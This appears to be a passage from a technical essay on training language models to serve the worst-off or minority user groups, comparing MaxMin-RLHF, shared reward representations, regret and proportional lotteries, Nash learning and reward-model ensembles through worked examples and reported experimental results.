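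The main objection is that there is no single set of preferences that people have after discussion. In Lyon, where positions depended on luck, fairness arguments outnumbered arguments about the total payoff by about eleven to one. In a group that believed the rich had earned their money, the arguments and the result might be different. A designer could partly address this by running many groups with different members and relying on shifts that recur. Committing to use the post-discussion answers before seeing them would also help, because otherwise a designer who favours the worst-off can choose whichever answers, from before or after discussion, support that view.

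Changes that fade are harder to deal with. A critic would say that the rich members in Lyon were briefly generous to people they had just met, and that a policy for millions of strangers should not rest on this. A defender could reply that talking to poorer people made the rich members take them seriously, and that the rich members' usual indifference is the real distortion. The experiment cannot settle this. But an underlying preference is supposed to be one that a person would endorse on reflection, and a preference that largely disappears when the person moves to another group is weak evidence of what they would endorse. The changes among median members are better evidence because they lasted and those members had no money at stake.

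For choosing a welfare rule, the best available answers probably come from people who have little to gain or lose and have discussed concrete options, including compromises. They should answer privately, preferably some time after the group has separated.

Other people's arguments about fairness, however, are no evidence of how badly a policy affects Z, and Z's members may play down their losses to seem reasonable to the people they have been talking to. Developers should therefore give everyone the relevant facts and ask about these losses privately before the discussion. They can ask again afterwards, because members of Z who have become used to poor treatment may realise from the conversation that others expect more. The later answer is probably better if Z's members now report larger losses and can point to something they learned, but the earlier answer is probably better if they report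 smaller losses after ten minutes with X and have learned nothing new about the policy.

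## Training a model to serve the worst-off group

RLHF trains a policy to raise a single score, so developers who want to apply maximin have to decide how to use the rewards of several groups. They can keep training on whichever group is currently doing worst, combine the groups' rewards for each response into one number, or leave the model unchanged and choose among its finished responses. These methods can lead to different policies, and all of them depend on knowing what the worst-off group wants, which is hard when that group has given little feedback.

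### MaxMin-RLHF step by step

The best-known method, from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), trains on the worst-off group. It starts with comparisons from many people and requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but not of which group that person belongs to.

The developers choose the number of groups and give each one a rough reward model. They then sort people into groups by expectation-maximisation. They put each person in the group whose reward model makes that person's choices, taken together, most probable, then refit each reward model to the comparisons made by the people in its group. They repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.

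Suppose one reward model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.192 and 0.180, so the person joins the first group. All of their answers then count towards that group's reward model, even though the other model fits those answers almost as well.

Once the reward models are ready, each round of training has three steps:

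1. Estimate the average reward that each group gets from the current policy's responses.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. With r_u as group u's reward model, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

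min over u of E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ starting model)

In the four-policy example, a model that starts at A would train on Z, which has the lowest utility under A, at 1. Z also has the lowest utility under B and C, so training continues until the model reaches C if the drift penalty is small. This assumes that the developers have put the groups' rewards on a common scale, because comparisons alone leave each group's zero point arbitrary.

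### The theorem about a single reward model

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem about ordinary RLHF. Pooled comparisons reflect an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data, η(u). Suppose a 20% minority chooses the shorter of two responses 90% of the time, and the majority chooses it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 26%, 16 percentage points from the majority's rate and 64 from the minority's.

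The theorem turns this error into a loss for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues compare the policy that ordinary RLHF produces with the policy that would be ideal for group u, and score both by the group's own reward minus the drift penalty. The difference is the group's loss, and they prove that

loss for group u ≥ λ / (64 β² L) · ε (1 − η(u)) / D²

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. It is positive only if u differs from some other group more than any third group does. β is the strength of the drift penalty, and λ, L and D are constants that depend on the policy and the features the reward model uses. The guaranteed loss is therefore larger if the group's preferences are unusual, it supplied a small share of the data, or the penalty is weak. In the four-policy example, X and Y answer every comparison the same way, so the theorem guarantees a loss only for Z.

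The exact formula may be wrong, because the proof sketch squares the gap in rewards, which suggests that ε(1 − η(u)) should be squared too. Neither factor can exceed 1, so squaring would make the guaranteed loss smaller, though it would still depend on the same quantities.

What Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result does not show that their own method escapes the problem. The theorem compares RLHF with a separate ideal policy for each group, and no method that gives everyone the same policy can match that when the ideals differ. For example, under maximin, X gets policy C and loses 4 points compared with A. The theorem gives good reason to learn the groups' rewards separately, but only the arguments for maximin itself can justify then training on the lowest one.

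### The experiments of 2024

The original experiments used models that were small even for their time, and computer programs supplied all the preferences. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that the method can work.

In the smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated 80% majority preferred positive reviews, and a 20% minority preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews very positive but left them long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. The compromise was easy because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone.

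The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. Each of three datasets combined two groups with different preferences. Expectation-maximisation assigned every simulated annotator to the correct group after four rounds. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the model's accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

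The researchers then trained policies and used GPT-4 to judge how often each group would prefer the new model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell below gives the win rate for the group that was the majority in the uneven data, followed by the win rate for the minority.

| Training method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
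| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF helped the minority in all three datasets without hurting the majority. But it appears to have learned its reward models from equal numbers of users in each group, so the middle row is the fairest comparison. Balancing the data alone produced between about half and four-fifths of the minority's improvement. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of around 7 percentage points. The results agree across the three datasets, but none of the smaller differences would be convincing alone.

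### When the worst-off group is also small

A minority most needs protection when it is small, and an even split doesn't test that case. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20%. With smaller shares, the minority's score fell well below what a policy trained on the true rewards could achieve.

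Each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons, so a small group's model is less accurate. The error in a fitted reward model shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. If a minority supplied 100 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons and the majority supplied the rest, the error in the minority's model is about ten times the majority's. Training can then raise the minority's estimated reward without giving its members what they want. The developers would see the lowest score rising and have no reason to suspect a problem.

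Mukherjee and colleagues propose that the groups share part of the reward model. People who disagree about length may still agree that an answer should be correct, so the majority's comparisons can help the developers learn to recognise correctness. In their model, group u's reward is

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

The vector φ(x, y) is a long list of numbers that describes the prompt and response. The matrix B reduces it to K traits, such as correctness or brevity, and everyone's comparisons help fit B. Each group then needs only K weights, w_u, for how much it cares about each trait. In the theory these weights add up to 1, so with two traits, a single number describes a group.

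They tested this method on film reviews, school mathematics and single-turn dialogue. The groups in the first two tasks were simulated. In a new version of the review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority put 70% of the weight on a positive tone and 30% on brevity. In the mathematics task, a small model solved word problems. Both groups put 20% of the weight on a correct answer. The majority put the other 80% on brevity, and the minority put it on detailed explanation. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks.

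| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so sharing closed only part of the gap. Sharing helped at every minority size on reviews, where both groups valued brevity. On mathematics, where one group wanted short answers and the other wanted long ones, it helped only when the minority was 10% or less. A larger minority may have enough data of its own that borrowing from people with opposite tastes does more harm than good. The MaxMin scores on mathematics also vary irregularly, with a 1% minority scoring higher than a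 5% one, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern.

Sharing reduces the number of comparisons a small group has to supply, but the group still has to supply some, however much data the majority provides. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset, not the size of the group. This bound can't hold for a group that supplied no comparisons, because nothing would determine its weights.

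### Whether maximin needs more data than the average

Developers might worry that maximin is harder to learn than the utilitarian rule, because it depends entirely on one group. Zhong and colleagues prove the same error bound for the average, Nash welfare and maximin. They know which group each comparison came from, use a shared representation like the one above, and fix in advance the constant that keeps rewards positive. The welfare lost through imperfect data is then at most a constant times

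C · √( (r² + d · r² · log(d) / M + log(M/δ)) / n )

M is the number of groups, n is the number of comparisons from each, d is the number of features, r is the number of shared traits, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If the groups differ in size, n is the number of comparisons from the smallest. The term with d comes from learning the shared traits, and it shrinks as more groups contribute. The r² term comes from learning each group's own weights and does not shrink with more groups. C measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy's responses, for the group they cover least well.

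The minimum can be as easy to learn as the average, because if every group's estimated welfare is within 0.1 of the truth, then so are the average and the minimum. The actual errors may still differ, since errors in different groups often partly cancel in an average, while a minimum can depend on a single bad estimate.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a simulation with 24 groups in three clusters, where half the groups supplied twice as much data as the rest. Learning the groups' rewards jointly led to higher Nash welfare than learning each separately. Two methods that fitted one reward model to everyone stayed well below the best policy no matter how much data they had. One of them gave each group equal total weight, so unequal sample sizes cannot explain its failure.

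In a less reassuring analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, maximin needs extra data to identify the worst-off group. The amount grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly that group stands out, so halving Δ multiplies the extra data by 16. The two results don't contradict each other, because both give an amount of data that is sufficient but may not be necessary. If two groups are almost tied for last place, telling them apart takes a lot of data, but confusing them hardly changes the lowest welfare.

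Mukherjee and colleagues' way of measuring Δ also has a problem. They assume that the lowest-reward group is the one whose ideal policy spreads its probability most evenly over the possible responses. An even spread means that the group's preferences are weak, but the group isn't necessarily badly off. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards can lift it out of last place without changing its ideal policy, so the assumption can hold only after someone has fixed the zero point of each group's rewards.

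### Minimising the largest regret

Training on regret instead of reward avoids the zero-point problem. In the four-policy example, minimising the largest regret leads to policy B, under which no group falls more than 2 points short of its best outcome.

Developers can adapt the MaxMin-RLHF loop to minimize the largest regret of any group. The loss in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem is already a group's regret. Developers would train a separate policy for each group, note its score, and then train the common policy on whichever group scores furthest below what its own policy achieved. This requires one extra training run per group. It also gives noisy reward models more influence, because a policy trained against a noisy model tends to look better than it is, which inflates the group's apparent regret.

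Allowing the policy to choose at random changes the result. A policy that follows B three-quarters of the time and A the rest gives X 8.5, Y 6.25 and Z 2.5 on average. The largest regret falls from 2 to 1.5, which is now the regret of both X and Z. The mixture is therefore better than B by this measure, even though the worst-off group gets 2.5 instead of 3. This makes regret a reasonable target when groups have different tastes but are otherwise equally well served, such as people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones, but a poor target when the aim is to help a group that has less to begin with.

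Another method, from Ramesh and colleagues (2024), uses prediction error instead of regret. According to *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), it does without reward models and gives more weight to groups whose comparisons the policy currently fits worst. That can direct training towards a neglected group, but also towards a group whose members answer carelessly. No policy can fit random answers well, so people who choose at random would keep getting weight that could have gone to people with a real complaint.

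### The minimum of averages and the average of minimums

Because a model answers many prompts, maximin training has to average over prompts as well as take the minimum over groups, and the order of these two steps can change the policy. Suppose an assistant receives two prompts equally often. For each prompt, it can give a response worth 10 to the first group and 0 to the second, one worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, or one worth 4 to both.

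| Policy | Minimum of averages | Average of minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Favour one group on each prompt | 5 | 0 |
| Always give the response worth 4 to both | 4 | 4 |

Suppose an assistant can either always give a response worth 4 to both groups or alternate which group gets 10 and which gets 0. Alternating gives each group 5 on average, but one of them gets 0 on each prompt. MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's rewards over all prompts and then takes the lowest average, so alternating scores higher. If a method instead takes the lowest reward for each response and then averages these, the response worth 4 to both scores higher. The average of the minimums can never be higher than the minimum of the averages, so a developer who reports only the minimum of the averages is giving the more flattering figure.

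The choice resembles the earlier one between applying maximin to people's chances and to final outcomes. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which half of the people value three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Maximin picks the middle response if the model must always give the same response, which is the case they consider. But if the model may choose between the first and third responses by tossing a coin, everybody gets 0.5 on average, so the minimum of averages is the same as for the middle response.

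Averaging first makes sense if the same people use the assistant often and a good answer can make up for a bad one, as participants in the hotel experiment seemed to think. It makes less sense if different members of a group send different prompts, because someone who only asks the kind of question on which their group gets 0 gains nothing from the 10 that other members receive. It is also unsuitable when later answers cannot undo the harm from a bad one, such as advice to take a dangerous dose.

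Taking the minimum first is simpler to implement, since it gives each response a single reward that ordinary RLHF can use. But it blocks harmless trades. If the two prompts are requests for a joke and a recipe, most people would probably accept a joke they dislike in return for a recipe they love. Developers could combine the approaches by averaging first while requiring every response to meet a floor. In the example, a floor of 3 rules out both one-sided responses and leaves the one worth 4 to both, while a floor of 0 allows alternating between the one-sided responses.

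### Re-ranking finished texts

Developers can also apply a welfare rule without training the policy on it. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) did this in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, using a 70-billion-parameter language model to write statements that small groups could agree on. Participants in the United Kingdom wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits, and the model drafted 16 statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft, based on their opinion. A welfare function from the power-mean family combined the predictions for each draft into a score, and the system showed the group the draft with the highest score.

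Because the rule only ranks drafts, developers can switch from the average to maximin without retraining. The rule applies to each question separately, so maximin protects the strongest dissenter on each question and never offsets losses on one question with gains on another.

The main version selected the draft with the highest predicted average. Its statements received higher average ratings from the group than those from three other versions of the system, including one that used the same writing model but showed an unranked draft. The lowest rating within the group was also higher, even though the drafts were ranked only by predicted average. The improvement over the unranked version was small but statistically significant. About half of the questions divided the group, and on 41% of these, at least one statement had everyone's support.

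The utilitarian choice had a higher minimum rating than the other systems' statements, but that comparison did not include the drafts maximin would have chosen, so it doesn't show that the utilitarian rule serves dissenters better than maximin does. When Bakker and colleagues compared welfare functions directly, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest rating. They suggest that the statements with the highest average already took account of minority views. That is plausible for a text that can mention several concerns at once, but less likely when one person's gain is another's loss, as in the four-policy table.

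A welfare function cannot protect people whose opinions the system never receives. In another test, the researchers sometimes left out one or two participants' opinions without telling the group. Those participants agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, though they rated its quality about the same.

Re-ranking can also choose only from what the model writes. If one response in a hundred serves group Z well, a set of 16 drafts contains such a response about 15% of the time. The other 85% of the time, maximin can only pick the least bad draft. Training changes which responses the model tends to produce, so it can help when none of the drafts is good. Re-ranking is still an easy way to try several welfare rules on real users before committing to one. But Bakker and colleagues had to assume that predicted agreement means the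 same for different people, so re-ranking doesn't avoid the problem of comparing them.

### The lowest score and the fairness index

After training, developers need to check whether the worst-off group is doing better. Srewa and colleagues report both the lowest group score and a fairness index, which measures how similar the groups' scores are. For one question, the index is

1 / (1 + (σ/μ)²)

where μ is the average of the groups' scores and σ is their standard deviation. It equals 1 if all groups score the same. Applied to the utilities in the four-policy table, with each group counted once, it gives:

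| Policy | Lowest utility | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.72 |
| B | 3 | 0.88 |
| C | 4 | 0.97 |
| D | 3.5 | 1.00 |

The index ranks D first even though every group is better off under C, so it measures strict equality, not how well the worst-off group is doing. It also depends on where zero is set, since adding 10 to every utility raises A's index from 0.72 to 0.95. Values close to 1 can be misleading, because a score of 0.94 means the standard deviation is still about a quarter of the average.

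Srewa and colleagues designed their training method, APPA, for groups that want to keep their data private. A central server sends the model's responses to each group, which returns its scores but not its data. The server keeps a running average of each group's past scores and gives more weight to groups with lower averages. If two groups average 0.7 and 0.8, the first gets 73% of the weight and the second gets 27%. The server then combines the weighted scores into one reward for each response. When the scores are nearly equal, it uses a plain average.

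The experiments compared APPA with training on the plain average and with training on the lowest group score for each response. The models had between 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters and answered survey questions, and each group's score measured how closely the model's answers matched that group's. On a survey of different countries, APPA had the highest average score and the highest score for the worst-served country for all three models. Training on the lowest group score for each response produced a similar fairness index but a lower score for the worst-served country. This can happen because such training raises the average of the lowest scores across responses, while the reported score is the lowest of the groups' average scores. It also ignores every other group's score for a response.

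The measures disagreed more clearly on a survey of American demographic groups. In a task where one of the models ranked the possible answers, the worst-served group scored 0.294 with training on the lowest score and 0.285 with APPA. APPA had the better fairness index and a higher average score (0.499 versus 0.434). A developer who looked only at the index would have chosen APPA, which was slightly worse for the worst-served group, though the 0.009 difference may not mean much.

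These scores measure how well a model reproduces a group's opinions, not how well off its members are. In a breakdown of eight American groups for one model, men scored lowest after APPA training. Another language model predicted the groups' answers, because many groups had answered only some of the questions. If those predictions are wrong for a small group, its score can rise while the model being trained moves away from what the group's members think.

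### Noise in the lowest score

The lowest of several estimates tends to be too low. Suppose ten groups are equally well off at 5, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and the developers ask 25 people in each group. Each group's average then has a standard error of 0.4, and the lowest of the ten averages will be about 4.4. With 50 groups, it will be about 4.1. The developers would see a worst-off group where none exists, and training would favour it. Small groups have the noisiest averages, so they would often appear worst off.

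A simple check is to use half of the answers to find the group with the lowest average and the other half to estimate that group's average again. The second average will probably be close to 5 if the group came last by chance, but it will still be low if the group really is worse off. The answers should also be newly collected from people, because a policy trained on a reward model will usually score well on that same model.

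Noise can also hide a real problem. If a group's answers have a standard deviation of 2, developers need answers from about 60 members to estimate the group's average to within half a point. If the group makes up 1% of users, a random sample would need about 6,000 people to include that many members. Recruiting members of small groups directly is much cheaper, but it only works for groups that developers already know about.

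Zhong and colleagues handle uncertainty during training by judging each policy on the lowest rewards plausible given the data. Suppose one group's estimated welfare is 5, give or take 0.5, and a smaller group's is 5.5, give or take 2. The lowest plausible values are 4.5 and 3.5, so training favours the smaller group even though its estimate is higher. This guards against neglecting people about whom little is known, but it can also take welfare from a group known to be badly off and give it to one that is merely hard to measure. So it's better to collect more answers from the uncertain group when possible.

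### People hidden inside a well-served group

A good group average doesn't guarantee that each member is doing well. MaxMin-RLHF can miss badly off members because it groups people by what they prefer, not by how well off they are. Two people who both want short answers will end up together, even if one finds long answers mildly annoying and the other can't use them at all because of a reading disability. If developers look for two groups when there are three, the smallest will probably be merged into one of the others, and its members' preferences will look like noise.

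Sorting people by known characteristics has a similar weakness. Suppose a service has equal numbers of urban women, rural women, urban men and rural men. Urban women and rural men have a welfare of 8, while rural women and urban men have 4. Women, men, urban users and rural users then each average 6. A developer who checks sex and location separately will find no gap, although half of the users have half the welfare of the rest. Checking every combination of characteristics would reveal the gap, but as characteristics are added, the groups soon become too small to give reliable averages.

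Developers can avoid drawing boundaries between groups by looking at individuals, for example by measuring the average welfare of the worst-off tenth of all users. One mistaken estimate affects this average less than it affects the lowest individual score. Some people will appear in the bottom tenth only because they were unlucky in the questions they got, so developers should collect several answers from each person, use some to identify the bottom tenth, and use the rest to measure its welfare.

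Talking to some of these people would then help show what they have in common. If many have a reading disability, developers can treat them as a group, recruit more people like them, and fit a reward model to their answers. People who stopped using the assistant because it served them badly won't appear in these figures, so developers would have to look for them among former users.

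## Voting, proportional and multi-model methods

Developers who train on the worst-off group need a common scale of welfare to identify that group. Other methods need no such scale. Some rely only on how many people prefer one response to another, others give different people different models, and still others use public votes on written principles. A small group may do well or badly under each method, usually for reasons unrelated to how badly off it is.

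### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A lottery, in this context, is a set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible response. If p(y, z) is again the share of people who prefer y to z, the margin between them is

M(y, z) = p(y, z) − p(z, y)

A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or more. We can picture this as a game in which two players each choose a lottery and draw a response from it. A randomly chosen person then picks the response they prefer, and the player who drew it wins. A player who chooses a maximal lottery wins at least half the time, whichever lottery the opponent chooses.

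Suppose 100 users rank three responses, P, Q and R:

| Users | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | P, Q, R |
| 35 | Q, R, P |
| 20 | R, P, Q |

P beats Q by 65 to 35, Q beats R by 80 to 20, and R beats P by 55 to 45, so the majorities form a cycle. In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 60 points for Q over R, 10 for R over P and 30 for P over Q, so P gets 60%, Q gets 10% and R gets 30%. Against P, this lottery loses by 30 points the 10% of the time it picks Q and wins by 10 points the 30% of the time it picks R, so it ties on average. It also ties on average against Q and R.

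The 20 users in the smallest group get their favourite 30% of the time, while the group of 35 gets its favourite only 10% of the time. The Borda rule would have picked Q, the smallest group's last choice, by 115 points to 110 for P and 75 for R. But the smallest group's 30% depends on its place in the cycle. If six of the 35 users switched to the ranking P, Q, R, P would beat both alternatives and be chosen 100% of the time. The smallest group would then never get R, even though none of its members had changed their rankings.

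A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote, and the maximal lottery always gives it all the probability. In the four-policy example, A beats each of B, C and D by eight votes to two. A lottery that gives those three a total probability of t loses to A by a margin of 0.6t, so the only maximal lottery always picks A. This would still be true if Z made up 49% of users. Repeating the vote doesn't give Z a turn either, because the same majority wins each time.

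Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this idea to language models. Developers fit a model that predicts which of two responses a random person would prefer, then train the policy against opponents built from versions of itself. They usually penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model, which leaves some probability on responses other than the winner. That can help Z a little, but only if the starting model already tended to produce what Z wants.

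Exact copies of a response have no effect on maximal lotteries. In the earlier example, six duplicates of D would make Z the Borda winner, but A beats each duplicate and so still wins under maximal lotteries. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that copies that differ even slightly can still change the lottery.

### Why the average guarantee doesn't protect a minority

The main argument for Nash learning is that it loses as little average utility as possible in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is about η/2 for large η, where η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. As described earlier, no rule can do better with one comparison per person. The guarantee also holds when developers limit how far the policy may drift, as long as they compare it with other policies under the same limit.

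Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short version of the proof. Suppose a person gets utility u from the lottery's response and v from a rival's, both between 0 and 1. The expected margin in favour of the lottery's response is 2σ(η(u − v)) − 1, where σ is the logistic function. Let t = 2σ(η) − 1, which is the margin when one response is worth 1 and the other 0. The margin grows more slowly as the gap in utility widens, so a gain of d adds at most (η/2)d and a loss of d subtracts at least t·d. In both cases,

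margin ≤ (η/2) · u − t · v

If we average over everyone, the left-hand side is at least zero, because a maximal lottery does not lose to any rival. Taking the best possible lottery as the rival gives

best average utility ≤ (η / 2t) · average utility of the maximal lottery

The factor η / 2t is the same f(η) that gave the unavoidable distortion earlier.

Distortion concerns only the average. The proof fails when applied to members of Z alone, because they all prefer every other policy to A, so the margin is as negative as possible.

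### Answers in proportion to support

A fairer lottery might choose each group's favourite response in proportion to the group's size. Picking a user at random and following that person's first choice would do this. Social choice theorists call this method random dictatorship. In the four-policy example, it selects A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time.

However, pairwise comparisons alone don't show how many people rank each response first. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses in the order a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In a second population, half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. Every comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, but b is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second.

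*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper limit on the share of people who rank each response first. Anyone who ranks a response first must prefer it in every comparison, so that share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate. The method gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate.

| Policy | Ranked first by | Lowest win rate | Probability |
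|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| B | 0% | 20% | 17% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Z's average utility is now 1.8, compared with 1 under A. X gets 9.0 and Y gets 6.5. Part of Z's improvement is accidental, because B receives 17% even though nobody ranks it first. Random dictatorship would give Z only 1.6.

Kim and colleagues prove that the method satisfies several axioms. Moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability, and the method respects unanimous preferences. It also limits what a group can gain by misreporting, which the next section discusses. The most important axiom here is population-proportional alignment, which requires every group of people with the same first choice to get that choice with at least some positive fraction of the probability the group's size warrants. In the table, this fraction is 83% for both A's supporters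 and C's.

The fraction can be much lower when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues show that no method based on comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. With 100 responses, that is 2%. Developers can calculate a lower bound for their own data by dividing 1 by the sum of the lowest win rates.

No method can both give every group a share and always choose the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, here called s, that moves between the two aims. It makes each probability proportional to

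lowest win rate · exp(s · lowest win rate)

At s = 0 this is the proportional method. At s = 5, A already gets about 98% in the four-policy example.

### Tests of the proportional method

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a three-billion-parameter language model. In one language task, 1,000 simulated evaluators had favourites among ten colours. In two others, GPT-4.1 stood in for groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The table compares the most proportional setting with standard methods. The last column gives the probability that the least-represented group received, as a fraction of the probability it warranted.

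| Task | Method | Win rate | Fraction for the least-represented group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Colours | Proportional | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | Proportional | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | Proportional | 84.0% | 0.50 |
| Style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |

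The win rate is the chance that a random person prefers the method's choice to a random film or, in the language tasks, to the original model's answer. Proportionality lowered it substantially for films and colours but only slightly for expertise and style. The benefit for expertise was also small. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker pattern to errors by GPT-4.1, which also had to classify the responses. Even the proportional method gave the least-represented colour only 9% of what its support warranted, so the language results are preliminary evidence at best.

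The method also ties a group's share to its size, regardless of its need. If Z were 1% of users, it would get policy C about 1% of the time, whether policy A was a nuisance or a disaster for its members. Proportional chances also make little sense for some questions. If a chatbot gave information about dangerous doses in 20% of conversations because 20% of people wanted it to, it would refuse most nurses and still inform some teenagers in distress. Proportional chances work better for film recommendations, where a poor choice wastes an evening.

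### Ensembles that match the observed disagreement

Developers can also preserve disagreement by fitting several reward models and training a policy on each. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do this without knowing who gave which answer. They call an ensemble of reward models pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of models that prefer one response to another matches the share of people who do. In the four-policy example, an ensemble is perfectly calibrated if it gives weight 0.8 to a model that ranks the policies A, B, C, D and weight 0.2 to a model that ranks them C, D, B, A.

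A few models can approximate the preferences of even a large and varied population. Suppose k people are picked at random and each person's ranking is used as a model with equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers y to z, the expected squared error in the sample's estimate of p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of eight models must therefore have an average squared error across pairs of at most about 0.031, or a typical error of about 18 percentage points.

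An ensemble can also miss a small group. Eight randomly chosen people will include nobody from a 2% minority about 85% of the time. This omission barely changes the calibration error, because leaving the minority out shifts each predicted share by at most two points.

The paper's treatment of outliers threatens minorities more directly. An ensemble could include a model with extreme views that most people would reject, so the paper proves that developers can remove such models without losing much calibration. It measures how often a model disagrees with a random person about a random pair of responses. In the four-policy example, the majority's model disagrees 17% of the time and Z's model 67% of the time, so a developer who removed every model with more than three times the lowest disagreement would remove Z's. Someone should check what a model prefers before deleting it, because the measure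 doesn't distinguish a dangerous view from an unusual need.

To build an ensemble, the researchers fit one reward model to the percentages of annotators who preferred each response, then fit the next to the remaining errors, and so on. They tested this on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with scores from models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models matched the observed percentages better than any single model could by predicting unanimous support for the majority's choice. That baseline is rather weak, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can express a 60–40 split through a small difference in scores. Gains levelled off at about six models. The models in each ensemble ranked responses differently, but the researchers did not train a separate chatbot on each one or ask users whether the results served them better.

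An ensemble's members also need not correspond to real groups. Many different mixtures of rankings fit the same anonymous percentages, so a developer should not label one model "nurses" just because it favours giving doses.

How developers use an ensemble matters as much as how they fit it. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest showing several of the models' answers or merging them into one, drawing a model at random according to its weight, or choosing the model that best matches what a user has asked for. With the two-model ensemble above, Z's average utility is 1.6 under a random draw and 4 when each user is matched to the right model.

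### One model per group

If the assistant can answer users separately, it can follow policy A for groups X and Y and policy C for group Z. X then gets 10, Y gets 7 and Z gets 4, for an average of 7.9. Each group gets the most that any of the four policies in the table would give it, so the utilitarian rule and maximin now favor the same arrangement. Z still has the least, but its members no longer lose anything to the majority.

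In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find such groups. They assume that people largely agree on what a value such as benevolence means in practice but weigh it differently against other values. Their algorithm uses everyone's comparisons to learn one reward for each value. It then groups people with similar weights into clusters and trains a policy for each cluster.

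They judge the result partly by how accurately each person's cluster predicts that person's preferences, averaged over everyone, and partly by how different the clusters are. Both measures can favour merging a small group into a larger one. If Z were 2% of users, giving its members the majority's ranking would lower average accuracy only from 100% to about 98%.

Real people belong to several groups at once, and the data soon become too sparse to fit a model to every combination of groups. Brodkey and colleagues address this with an algorithm that keeps one lottery for each group on a predetermined list. A user in three of these groups gets a weighted mixture of the three lotteries. After each comparison, the algorithm adjusts the lotteries of all the user's groups and gives more weight to those that would have done better than the mixture.

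With enough data, every listed group gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning provides only for the population as a whole. If a group's members share a favourite response that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss. The number of groups has little effect on how much data the method needs, but the error bound is larger for groups that supply fewer comparisons, so small groups remain a problem, as they were for MaxMin-RLHF.

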